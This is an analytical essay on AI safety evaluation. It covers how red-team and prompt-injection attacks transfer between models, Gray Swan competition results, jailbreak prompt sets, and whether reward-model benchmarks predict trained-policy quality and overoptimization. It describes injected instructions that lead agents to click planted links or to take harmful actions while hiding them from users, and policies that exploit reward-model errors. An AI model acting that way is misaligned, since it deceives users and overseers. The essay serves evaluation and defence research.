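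Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested how the choice of target model affects other models' scores. They filtered four existing datasets, using each of 18 models in turn as the target. The filtering algorithm trained simple classifiers on the target's internal representations of the questions, then removed the questions that these classifiers usually got right. Stronger targets produced sets that were harder for almost every model. On MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest target, no model scored above 45%, which is only a little better than guessing.

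So difficulty carried over, but the ranking of the models changed with the choice of reference. Some of this is noise, because a handful of questions can reorder models that all score between 35% and 45%. The penalty for the reference model was more systematic. Tested models that shared its pretrained base fell several places in almost every case and never rose. Phang and colleagues had fine-tuned the tested and reference models separately, so sharing a base was enough to pass on the penalty. This matters for safety testing because the reference and tested models are often fine-tuned from the same or a closely related base.

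Phang and colleagues found signs of the same penalty in ANLI, a dataset that people wrote to fool certain models. RoBERTa-Large was the target in the second and third rounds. Most models scored at chance on those rounds, but RoBERTa-Large scored markedly below it. A model that knew nothing about the task would score at chance, so the lower score comes from how the examples were selected. Phang and colleagues had only two suitable target models, so they didn't draw strong conclusions about datasets written by people.

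The filter also kept a disproportionate number of questions on which human annotators had disagreed. Safety sets can have a similar problem, because a prompt goes into the set if a judge wrongly marks a harmless response as a failure.

Around the same time, developers began collecting attacks on chat models in bulk. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) released 38,961 attacks against models of three sizes and four types. Models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback became harder to attack as they grew, while the other three types showed no trend with size. If an evaluator kept only the successful attacks from a collection like this, most would tend to come from the models that were easiest to break.

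### How often attacks on one model work on another

The size of the error depends on how many failures two models share. Researchers have measured this by *transfer*, the share of successful attacks on one model that also succeed on another. An early result comes from Rainbow Teaming, an automated method that generates varied adversarial prompts. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) reports that Rainbow Teaming's prompts succeeded at least 90% of the time against the Llama 2 chat models they targeted. On other models, the success rate was on average half the rate on the original target. Prompts transferred better from safer models to less safe ones than the reverse.

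Most of the newer measurements are about *agents*, models that use tools to carry out tasks, and *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that the agent will read. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the worked example above. It tests six models on the same 630 items, made by combining 18 ordinary web tasks with 35 injection templates. A model failed an item if it clicked on the planted button or link. Nobody had selected the items because they had beaten a particular model, so each model's failure rate covers the whole pool. The rates ranged from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1.

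Of the items GPT-5 failed, Claude Sonnet 3.7 also failed 90% and DeepSeek-R1 88.8%. A red-team set built by attacking GPT-5 and keeping only its failures would therefore have made the two models look about equally weak, although over all 630 items Claude Sonnet 3.7 failed 20% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 more than twice as often.

Korgul and colleagues also report that attacks on weak models transfer poorly. Those that worked on DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on the other models 39.1% of the time on average, against 82.5% for those that worked on GPT-5. Much of this asymmetry is arithmetic. The number of failures that two models share is the same whichever one comes first, so

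transfer from A to B ÷ transfer from B to A = B's failures ÷ A's failures

The published percentages imply that GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 shared about 70 failures, which is most of GPT-5's roughly 80 but only about a quarter of DeepSeek-R1's 270. Even if DeepSeek-R1 had shared all of GPT-5's failures, only about 30% of DeepSeek-R1's could have transferred to GPT-5. Still, the overlap is roughly twice the 35 or so shared failures that would be expected by chance if the two models' failures were unrelated.

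The largest measurement of this kind comes from a competition run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, with support from several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI security institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. Of these, 8,648 succeeded, which generally required making the agent take a harmful action and hide it from the user. The organizers kept up to nine successful attacks for each pair of model and scenario, 2,679 in all, and reran them on the 13 models and two others.

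Only 44 of the saved attacks were collected against Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest model to break, and these succeeded on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. The 276 attacks collected against Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the easier models, succeeded 0% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5, 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and up to 64% on some of the more vulnerable models.

An evaluator who tested Claude Opus 4.5 with only the Qwen attacks would have given it a perfect score, but participants in the competition broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios. This is a real example of the third error from the worked example.

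Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack must exploit a basic weakness in how models follow instructions to overcome strong safety training, and that such weaknesses are widespread. This is plausible, but the competition can't isolate the effect, because participants could adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on the next. An attack that broke Claude Opus 4.5 may have already broken weaker models.

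How closely two models are related also matters. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), about an earlier Gray Swan competition with 22 models and 1.8 million attempts, found that models from the same developer had similar patterns of weakness. In a talk, *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Gray Swan's Andy Zou put the share of attacks that work across models at 15% to 50%. That range is too wide to convert a score on borrowed attacks into a failure rate without measuring the particular pair of models. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) leaves to future work the question of when red-teaming one model gives evidence about another. The later competition partly answers this for prompt injection, since it found that attacks on a weak reference model give very little evidence about a strong tested model.

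### Saved attacks compared with fresh ones

The 2026 competition also lets readers compare, for the same model, the share of attempts that succeeded while people were attacking it with the share of saved attacks that succeeded afterwards.

| Model | Fresh attempts that succeeded | Saved attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.8% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 45% |

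The second rate is five or six times the first for all three models, as expected, since every saved attack had already worked at least once. These three models rank in the same order on both rates. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro was by far the easiest of the 13 models to break in the competition, but it did better on the saved attacks than Qwen3 VL 235B (53%) and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51%). The mix of scenarios may explain part of this. Gemini 2.5 Pro was especially weak when it controlled a computer through screenshots, and only eight of the 41 scenarios tested this.

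The fresh rate isn't a failure rate for ordinary use either. It depends on how skilled the attackers were and where they spent their time, and the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. Attackers could also read the whole conversation before writing an attack, which a real attacker usually couldn't. But fresh attacks are at least adapted to the model being tested. Zou argues that static benchmarks with non-adaptive attacks give "a false sense of security". *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), similarly points out that real adversaries keep looking for new attacks and tailor them to particular targets.

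Pooling attacks from 13 models reduces the dependence on any single reference, but the models contribute unevenly. Over a third of the attacks (935 of 2,679) came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Nova 1 Premier and Qwen3 VL, because attacks on them succeeded so often. Only 44, under 2%, came from Claude Opus 4.5. At least half of those worked on it again, so they account for at least 22 of the roughly 67 saved attacks that succeeded against it. Without them, its attack success rate would have been at most 1.7%. A strong model that had not taken part in the competition would have had no such attacks counted against it.

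This complicates comparisons with the two models that the organizers added later. Gemini 3 Pro failed on 16% of the saved attacks, against 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the set includes 344 attacks that had already succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The improvement is too large for this selection alone to explain. Even if all 344 had worked again on Gemini 2.5 Pro, removing them would leave its failure rate at about 37%.

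The attacks that outsiders can download are a worse guide. To limit misuse, Gray Swan chose to release 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen but had not transferred to any of the closed models, so anyone who runs them on one of those models should expect almost all of them to fail.

### What a fixed set is good for

The best argument for fixed prompt sets is that every model gets the same test. When an automated attacker writes new prompts for each model, the results depend on how much computation it uses and on small details of the setup. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) proposed a shared test that does not depend on a single reference model. They started with 200 harmful goals, ran existing attack methods on four small open models, and kept the 500 prompts that defeated the most models.

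The selected prompts succeeded 81.8% of the time on average across ten models that were not used in the selection. Prompts picked at random from the same pool succeeded 53.1% of the time, and those from HarmBench, an established set, 18.4%. Many models evidently share some weaknesses, and a prompt that succeeds against several reference models is likely to exploit a shared one.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for the penalty that Phang and colleagues had found, but saw little sign of it. When they rebuilt the set without any Llama models among the references, Llama 3.1 70B's failure rate fell from 93.8% to 93.6% and its rank stayed the same. Removing the Gemma family lowered Gemma 2 27B's rate by 1.6 percentage points. Rankings from five differently built sets had an average correlation of 0.89 with the original ranking, where 1 would mean an identical order. The two studies don't really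 conflict, because Phang and colleagues filtered with one reference model at a time, so each set reflected its reference model's peculiarities. A prompt that must make several models fail is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one.

In the worked example, keeping only shared failures would make the comparison fairer, but the set would contain 100 prompts and both models would fail on all of them. The score would be even further from 5%, and the set would still miss the 400 failures specific to the tested model. Very effective prompts also make models harder to tell apart. With the most effective selection, 71% of model pairs had clearly different scores, compared with 84% for a selection that spread the prompts evenly over the harmful goals. Zhang and colleagues stress that their method doesn't replace red-teaming.

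*Regression testing*, which checks that a corrected fault doesn't return, requires less of a fixed set of prompts. Its results don't have to hold for prompts outside the set, so the way the prompts were selected does no harm. It does need a baseline, because models' answers are partly random. Dziemian and colleagues reran saved attacks on the same model they had come from, and many failed. A developer who saves 100 successful attacks, retrains the model and sees only 60 succeed may have fixed nothing. Rerunning the attacks several times on the old model too would show how much of the drop is due to chance.

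### Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan now does this kind of testing continuously. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety results, had reports on 78 models and 17 benchmarks in early December 2026. The attacks come from public competitions. There have been 19 since September 2024, with 8.5 million conversations and 147 models. The organizers hide the models' names from participants. Gray Swan keeps the benchmark items private so that they don't end up in training data.

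The tracker publishes both benchmark and competition rates. On its benchmark for chemical weapons, GPT-6.2 Astra has a 1.4% chance of breaking in one attempt and Gemini 4 Neon has a 5.7% chance. Its newest competition ran from November 16 to 27, 2026, and ranked 24 models by the share of attempts that broke them, from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The benchmark rates are easier to compare across releases because they don't depend on who attacked which model that month. But interpreting their absolute size requires knowing which models the attacks came from and how old the attacks are.

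Keeping the items private prevents accidental leaks, but developers can obtain some attacks legitimately. After the prompt injection competition, Gray Swan gave participating developers the attacks on their own models and on open models to help them make their systems more robust. This is a sensible use of the data, but if a developer trains its next model on those attacks, a good score on them no longer shows how the model handles others. The model in the worked example, for instance, scored 0% and still failed on 4% of all prompts. The next competition is a better check if the new model takes part, because people can then look for its current weaknesses.

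## What reward-model benchmarks predict about the trained policy

Reward-model benchmarks fix the answers as well as the prompts, unlike red-team prompt sets, which let the tested model write its own answers. A developer checks a reward model on answers that other models wrote, then uses it to train a policy that will write new ones. Several groups have tested how well benchmark scores predict the trained policy's performance by training policies with different reward models and comparing the outcomes. The scores predict fairly well how a reward model will do at picking the best of several answers. They predict the results of reinforcement learning much less well, and very little of the evidence concerns safety.

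### Accuracy depends on who wrote the pairs

The standard score is *accuracy*, the share of preference pairs that the reward model ranks correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define it for a prompt x as follows:

accuracy = probability that r(x, y) − r(x, y′) and r\*(x, y) − r\*(x, y′) have the same sign, for a pair {y, y′} drawn from D

Here r is the reward model, r\* is the "ground truth" reward that people's preferences are supposed to reflect, and D is a distribution over pairs of responses. Accuracy is always measured on some D. A benchmark's D depends on which models its creators collected responses from, but during reinforcement learning the reward model scores only responses from the policy being trained.

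An invented example shows how poorly a reward model's benchmark score can predict the trained policy's safety. A model can respond to a dangerous request in three ways: it can refuse, help bluntly, or help after a stern warning. Only the refusal is safe. The reward model learned from data in which warnings nearly always came with safe answers, so it gives help with a warning 2 points, a refusal 1 point and blunt help −1. The models that supplied the benchmark's responses and the new policy both fail 5% of the time, but in different ways.

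| | Benchmark's models | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 95% | 95% |
| Blunt help | 4.75% | 1% |
| Help with a warning | 0.25% | 4% |
| Reward model's accuracy on pairs of one refusal and one failure | 95% | 20% |
| Failure rate after best-of-16 selection | 4% | 48% |

The last row uses *best-of-N selection*, the simplest use of a reward model, in which the policy writes N answers and the user gets the one with the highest score. Any answer with a warning scores higher than every refusal, and the chance that 16 answers from the new policy include at least one with a warning is 1 − 0.96¹⁶, or 48%. Selecting answers with a reward model that is 95% accurate on the benchmark therefore makes this policy almost ten times as dangerous.

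Real differences are smaller, but they can still reverse a ranking. Razin and colleagues trained five reward models for one policy, a fine-tuned version of the small language model Pythia-2.8B, and used a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, as the ground truth. They trained the first only on pairs of the policy's own answers, the second only on pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of other models' answers, and the other three on mixtures. The first ranked 66.0% of the policy's pairs and 63.0% of UltraFeedback's pairs correctly, while the second scored 58.7% and 76.2%. An evaluator with only UltraFeedback pairs would have picked the second, which was the least accurate of the five on this policy.

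Developers usually make a reward model by further training a language model. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) gave reward models eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. Reward models built on a given model family tended to rank that family's answers higher than other reward models did. The difference was slight but statistically significant, and it remained when the researchers separated the reward models by training data.

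### Ten reward models with planted errors

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, ran one of the earlier systematic tests of whether a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the policy trained with it. Nobody can compute people's true preferences, so they used a synthetic setting. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct on the same kind of data, with a different share of the labels flipped at random for each. They then used each model in turn as the ground truth and the other nine as proxies for it, which gave 90 combinations.

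For each proxy, they measured how much of the possible improvement the policy achieved:

(J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π\*) − J(π₀))

J is the average ground-truth reward, π₀ is the starting policy, π is the policy optimised with the proxy, and π\* is the policy optimised with the ground truth. A value of 1 means that optimising with the proxy did as well as optimising with the ground truth.

The researchers optimised the policy with best-of-N selection and, separately, with *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the outcome for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. (A rank correlation of 1 means two lists are in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.) Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, which may be a little harsh for 0.75, but reward models of nearly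 equal accuracy often produced policies of quite different quality.

Measuring accuracy on the policy's own answers gave mixed results. For best-of-N, pairs written by the policy gave a correlation of 0.64, slightly below the 0.68 to 0.70 from three other models' pairs. For PPO, they gave 0.65, above the other models' 0.53 to 0.60. These gaps are not much larger than the uncertainty in each figure.

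The quality of the two answers in a pair mattered more. The most informative pairs for best-of-N contained a middling answer and a poor one, while those for PPO contained a good answer and a middling one. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO optimizes the policy more strongly, so its answers end up near the top of the quality scale, where the reward model then has to be accurate.

This result does not necessarily contradict the reversal that Razin and colleagues found, because the two groups made their reward models worse in different ways. Random label flips damage a reward model's judgment of answers from every source, so answers from almost any source will reveal the damage. The Pythia reward models were trained on answers from different sources, and testing them on another model's answers can hide that difference. Real reward models presumably have errors of both kinds.

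If a reward model's errors were pure noise, its accuracy would be enough to predict how useful it is. Wen and colleagues model this case as r = r\* + z, where r is the measured reward, r\* is the true reward, and z is independent noise, with r\* and z normally distributed. When the noise varies as much as the true reward, accuracy is 75% and half of any rise in the measured reward is a real improvement. Under the same assumptions, the real share is about 90% at 90% accuracy and under 10% at 60% accuracy. Some experimental results clearly departed from this relationship, so even randomly flipped labels didn't produce errors that behave like simple noise.

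The benchmark's correlation with PPO results also fell steadily as the researchers rewrote more of its prompts, even when the new wording kept the old meaning. Collecting five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation slightly, from 0.64 to 0.67 for plain accuracy, but with a fixed labelling budget the extra answers brought no significant advantage for PPO.

### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

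Accuracy depends only on the order of two scores, not the distance between them. Razin and colleagues show that this distance matters in reinforcement learning. They define *reward variance* as the variance of the reward model's scores over the policy's own answers to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two answers drawn independently from the policy.

Suppose a policy refuses a dangerous request half the time and complies half the time. One reward model scores refusals at 0.9 and compliance at 0.1, and another scores them at 0.51 and 0.49. Both are perfectly accurate on this policy's answers, but the variances of their scores are 0.16 and 0.0001. Reinforcement learning makes an answer more likely to the extent that its score exceeds the policy's average, so the second reward model provides almost no training signal.

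Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −⅓. The variance is 1,600 times smaller with the second reward model, so the minimum time is about twelve times longer. Multiplying all its scores by 40 would solve the problem, and developers do put reward models on a common scale. But a common scale doesn't help if most of the spread in the reward model's scores comes from answers that this policy never gives. The same reward model could separate another policy's answers widely and train that policy well, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy.

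The same arithmetic applies to rare failures. If the policy complies once in 1,000 times instead of half the time, the variance is only 0.00064 even with scores of 0.9 and 0.1, which is 250 times smaller than before. The reward model would rank every failure correctly but still have little influence on how often failures occur.

In their experiments with Pythia-2.8B, Razin and colleagues used the five reward models, the ground truth, and a version of the ground truth that kept every ranking but reduced the gaps between scores. After one pass through the training prompts, they compared each reward model's properties with the rise in ground-truth reward.

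| Property | Correlation with the rise in ground-truth reward |
|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's answers | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers | −0.51 |
| Reward variance averaged with both accuracies | 0.94 |

The negative figures come from only six reward models, because they exclude the ground truth, and one of the six was perfectly accurate but had the lowest variance by construction, so the figures don't mean that accuracy is harmful. Accuracy also mattered more in longer training. Training on one of the proxies beat training on the ground truth in the first couple of passes, but the gains from proxies levelled off sooner and could later reverse.

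To test whether the best reward model depends on the policy, the researchers took four public reward models with RewardBench scores between 65.4 and 90.9 and used each to train several policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families. Different policies did best with different reward models. RM-Gemma-2B, which had the lowest RewardBench score, had the highest reward variance for every policy, and training with it produced the largest rise in the reward it assigned. But it was inaccurate, and the ground-truth reward did not rise accordingly.

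Reward variance is easy to check because it requires only samples from the policy and the reward model's scores for them, with no human labels. Best-of-N selection doesn't need this check because it uses only the order of the scores, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

### RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2 is the most extensive of these tests and includes the best evidence that answers borrowed from other models can predict something useful. Malik and colleagues collected 1,865 prompts in six domains. The three largest are factuality, safety and "focus" (staying on the subject), and the others are mathematics, precise instructions, and questions with many equally good answers. About 70% of the prompts came from previously unpublished real conversations, so reward models are unlikely to have trained on them.

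Twenty models wrote the answers, except for some written by people. In most domains, the reward model is given one correct answer and three incorrect ones and must score the correct one highest, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores.

Malik and colleagues then tested 113 reward models on best-of-16 selection. Tülu 3 8B SFT, the supervised fine-tuned version of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, wrote 16 answers to each question in seven standard tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. Each reward model selected the answer it rated highest for each question, and the researchers scored the selected answers. The correlation between the reward models' benchmark scores and their average results on the seven tests was 0.87.

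This is a strong result for a benchmark made mostly of other models' answers. The finished version of Tülu 3 8B was one of the 20 models that supplied text, and the others included GPT-4o and models from the Llama and Qwen families. Whether an answer to a mathematics problem is correct doesn't depend on which model wrote it, and different models probably make many of the same mistakes. Pairs of answers from other models work well when the policy's own good and bad answers resemble them.

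The 0.87 figure depends on the choice of policy, and it applies to a fairly weak one that makes plenty of mistakes. Malik and colleagues also tried generating the 16 answers with stronger models, but too many of the answers were then correct, which left the reward models little to choose between. Even the seven tests correlated poorly with one another when stronger models were used.

One study used reinforcement learning (PPO) to train the same starting policy with 17 different reward models, then measured each trained policy's average score on nine tasks. The starting policy averaged 54.1.

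| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine that matched the policy | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three deliberately bad ones, trained on reversed labels | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Two trained on a different set of prompts | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

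Among the nine reward models that matched, a higher benchmark score did not lead to a better trained policy. The best PPO result, 60.7, came from the reward model with the second-lowest score. The benchmark did identify reward models bad enough to spoil the training, but above about 50 points, higher scores made no visible difference.

One of the eight others had the highest benchmark score of all 17 reward models and was also the best at picking among 16 answers. But in PPO it raised the policy's score only from 54.1 to 54.5, so a developer who chose the reward model by benchmark score would have gained almost nothing. Only two reward models did worse, and both were trained on reversed labels.

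Malik and colleagues call these five failures "off-policy", meaning that the reward model started from a different model than the policy did, or was trained on different prompts than those used in PPO. The term doesn't mean that the answers came from another model. The two starting models needn't differ much. For example, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tülu 3 8B SFT are both fine-tuned versions of the same base model.

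The benchmark was mostly off-policy, in the ordinary sense, for all 17 reward models. It still placed the Llama-based reward models correctly for best-of-16 selection with the same policy, so the use of other models' answers can't alone explain the failure in PPO. Low reward variance might, since it would slow PPO without affecting best-of-16, but the PPO experiment wasn't designed to isolate the cause. The evidence is also thin, with three reward models for one kind of mismatch, two for the other, and a single starting policy. The gap for the Llama-based reward models did persist when the researchers changed how strongly PPO keeps the policy close to its starting point.

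Switching benchmarks wouldn't have avoided the problem. Across the same 17 reward models, RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.89 to 0.97 with four other benchmark scores, and the Llama-based reward models scored highly on those benchmarks too. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of downloading that reward model.

### Benchmarks that follow the policy to the end

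The RewardBench 2 experiments used automatic tests as the final measure, while *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) used human judgments. Its benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, includes 16,038 pairs of answers from 20 models, with users' votes from Chatbot Arena. It also has 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each, which a program can check for correctness.

To find out what these scores predict, the team fine-tuned nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, each with a different reward model. They used *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a policy on a fixed set of preference pairs. The original model generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model's scores determined which answers counted as good or bad. The team then put the nine fine-tuned models on Chatbot Arena under anonymous names, where users cast 12,190 votes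 in six days. Four of the nine scored no better than the original model.

Simple accuracy on the human preference pairs predicted these ratings best, with a correlation of 0.77. The policy had written none of the answers in those pairs, so this is another case in which other models' answers were useful for prediction. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the ratings, although the team had picked its nine reward models from among the high scorers on that benchmark. A reward model's results in its weaker categories predicted the ratings slightly better than its average did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that the policy can exploit a weakness in any domain during training, much as the invented policy did with its warnings.

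With only nine reward models, though, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.95, even before allowing for the many combinations of metric and category that the team compared. DPO also demands less of a reward model than PPO does, because all the answers used for training came from the starting policy. Frick and colleagues warn that other training methods may make different demands on a reward model.

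*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied *generative reward models*, which are language models that write out a judgment before choosing the better answer. Two of them, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, scored within one percentage point of each other on three benchmarks. When the team used each to train the same policy, the measured reward rose steadily, but the policy improved with Qwen3-14B and its performance collapsed with RRM-32B.

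A reward model's written judgment can show that it chose the better reply for an unsound reason. It may correctly prefer a comforting reply to a cold one, but give the bullet points as its reason. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices had an unsound reason, against 40% for Qwen3-14B. Plain accuracy correlated only weakly with the quality of the trained policy (0.22 to 0.38), while a stricter score that also required a sound reason correlated strongly (0.92 to 0.96).

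The stricter score uses the same pairs, so an evaluator can apparently learn much more from another model's answers by examining why the reward model scores one higher than the other. But I expect the correlation to be lower in other settings.

The comparison covered only a handful of reward models, and the team had trained some of them to give sound reasons. Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and checked the reward models' reasons against them.

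Two other papers also report that a reward model's accuracy on fixed data did not reliably predict how it performed in training. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), reward models with 1.8 billion and 7 billion parameters did similarly well on preference pairs but differed when used in reinforcement learning. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares reward models that reason before judging with ones that answer directly, on creative writing. The reasoning models were more accurate on fixed validation data at every size, but the ranking often reversed when the models were used to guide training.

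*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can recognise what a particular user wants. Gemini 3 Flash wrote both answers in all 2,830 pairs, one following the user's known preferences and the other avoiding them. The best reward model reached 75.9% accuracy in its strongest category. Ma and colleagues then used six reward models with a very small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The rank correlation between benchmark scores and policy outcomes was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO.

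The paper describes its benchmark as a faithful predictor, mainly because older personalised benchmarks did worse, with rank correlations between 0.03 and 0.14. But with six reward models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The thousands of pairs make each accuracy figure precise, but the rank correlation is still computed from only six reward models.

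*PRMB* (2026), a benchmark of long counselling dialogues, has a rank correlation of 0.70 with best-of-N results averaged over four policies. RewardBench 2, which isn't about counselling, has a correlation of 0.63 with the same results. Judging from the reported significance levels, the comparison used about nine reward models, which is too few to tell the two correlations apart.

### How much of this concerns safety

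Nearly all these outcomes measure general quality. Safety makes up a sixth of the RewardBench 2 score, but none of the seven best-of-16 tests measures safety. The PPO policies are scored by a single average over nine tasks, which could hide a change in their safety. Frick and colleagues removed conversations that an automatic filter flagged as harmful. Lai and colleagues tested mathematics, science, coding, instruction following and general conversation. Even *PRMB*, whose subject is close to mental health, measures how closely the chosen replies resemble those of real counsellors rather than how many are harmful.

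Wen and colleagues come closest to testing whether a benchmark predicts the trained policy's safety, because they report results separately for RewardBench's safety prompts. Accuracy on the safety pairs had a rank correlation with the policy's score on safety prompts of 0.69 for best-of-N and 0.53 for PPO. Accuracy on difficult chat prompts predicted that score about equally well, at 0.71 and 0.52. But the scores came from another reward model, so the result doesn't show how often the policies produced anything dangerous.

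The unsafe answers in RewardBench 2 may also differ from those a trained policy would give. Most recent models correctly refused the 450 safety prompts, so Malik and colleagues used a wide range of models, including one chosen for its low safety, and added instructions that made models misbehave. In the example they print, the prompt asks for a guide to building a homemade tattoo gun; one answer refuses and the other three readily start listing parts. The top-ranked reward model scored 96.7% on this domain, which is good evidence that it can recognise open compliance. A carefully trained policy will probably fail in less obvious ways, such as giving help with a warning, as in the invented case. The benchmark contains few such answers if the models that wrote its answers rarely gave them.

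A correlation also doesn't show how often the policies fail. If five reward models led to policies that failed on 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5% of dangerous requests, a benchmark that ranked the reward models in that order would have a perfect rank correlation. It would still have one if every policy failed ten times as often.

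## Reward models when the policy keeps changing

A benchmark tests a reward model once, before anyone trains a policy with it. The policy's answers change during training, so the test result becomes less relevant as training continues.

A developer usually collects preference pairs from an early policy's answers, fits a reward model to most of the pairs and tests it on the rest. Suppose the reward model ranks 80% of the held-out pairs correctly. The developer then trains the policy to earn higher scores, and after a few hundred steps it often gives answers that the early policy almost never gave. The 80% figure doesn't measure how accurately the reward model ranks these new answers, even though its scores for them determine how the policy changes next.

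### Why training finds the errors

Any change in the policy can make an old test result unreliable. Training against the reward model is worse than a random change because it pushes the policy toward outputs that the reward model overrates.

In an idealised case, training maximises the average score minus a penalty for KL divergence from the early policy. The best policy by that standard multiplies each answer's probability under the early policy by exp(λ × score), where λ is larger when the penalty is weaker, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The answer's true quality doesn't appear in this formula.

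In a made-up example, λ = 12 and scores range from 0 to 1. The reward model scores nearly every answer correctly, but it overrates one rare kind and underrates another.

| Answer | Deserved score | Reward model's score | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 0.5 | 99.98% | 96.1% |
| Harmful | 0 | 1 | 0.01% | 3.9% |
| Excellent | 1 | 0 | 0.01% | 0.00002% |

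Before training, the two errors cancel, so the average score is 0.500 from both the reward model and a perfect judge. After training, the reward model's average rises to 0.519 but the perfect judge's falls to 0.481, so the policy got worse while its measured reward improved. A test on 1,000 pairs from the early policy would probably have missed the problem, since it had only an 18% chance of including a harmful answer.

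A random policy change would be as likely to favour the underrated answers as the overrated ones, so the errors would still tend to cancel. The KL divergence here is only 0.19 nats, so the policy doesn't need to move far for this to happen.

### The rise and fall of the true reward

In the experiment that Leike and colleagues reproduced, Ibarz and colleagues had seen true scores in Atari games collapse when the policy trained against a frozen reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same effect in language models. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised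 policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy's score went on rising. Gao and colleagues call this *overoptimization*. They write d for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one, and R for the gain in gold score:

Best-of-n selection: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

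The constants α and β depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, α sets how fast the policy improves at first, and β sets how fast the reward model's errors reduce that improvement. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

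Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, a divergence of about 6 nats. The formula then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 answers, or 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold very close to the starting point, because its slope there is infinite.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" didn't find a satisfactory formula for the proxy's score. This matters in practice because developers can see that score without extra measurement, but it keeps rising after the gold score peaks. Developers also can't reuse a KL limit from another method, since reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement. Adding a KL penalty didn't raise the gold score at a given divergence and had much the same effect as stopping early.

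Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. A larger policy didn't overoptimise sooner, since policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers outside the range of the training pairs. For instance, if the longer answer was always better in those pairs, the reward model may learn that longer is better at any length. The policy then keeps lengthening its answers past the point where it helps. Simple noise can't explain the fall, because in the noise model Wen and colleagues used, a higher measured reward still means a higher true reward on average.

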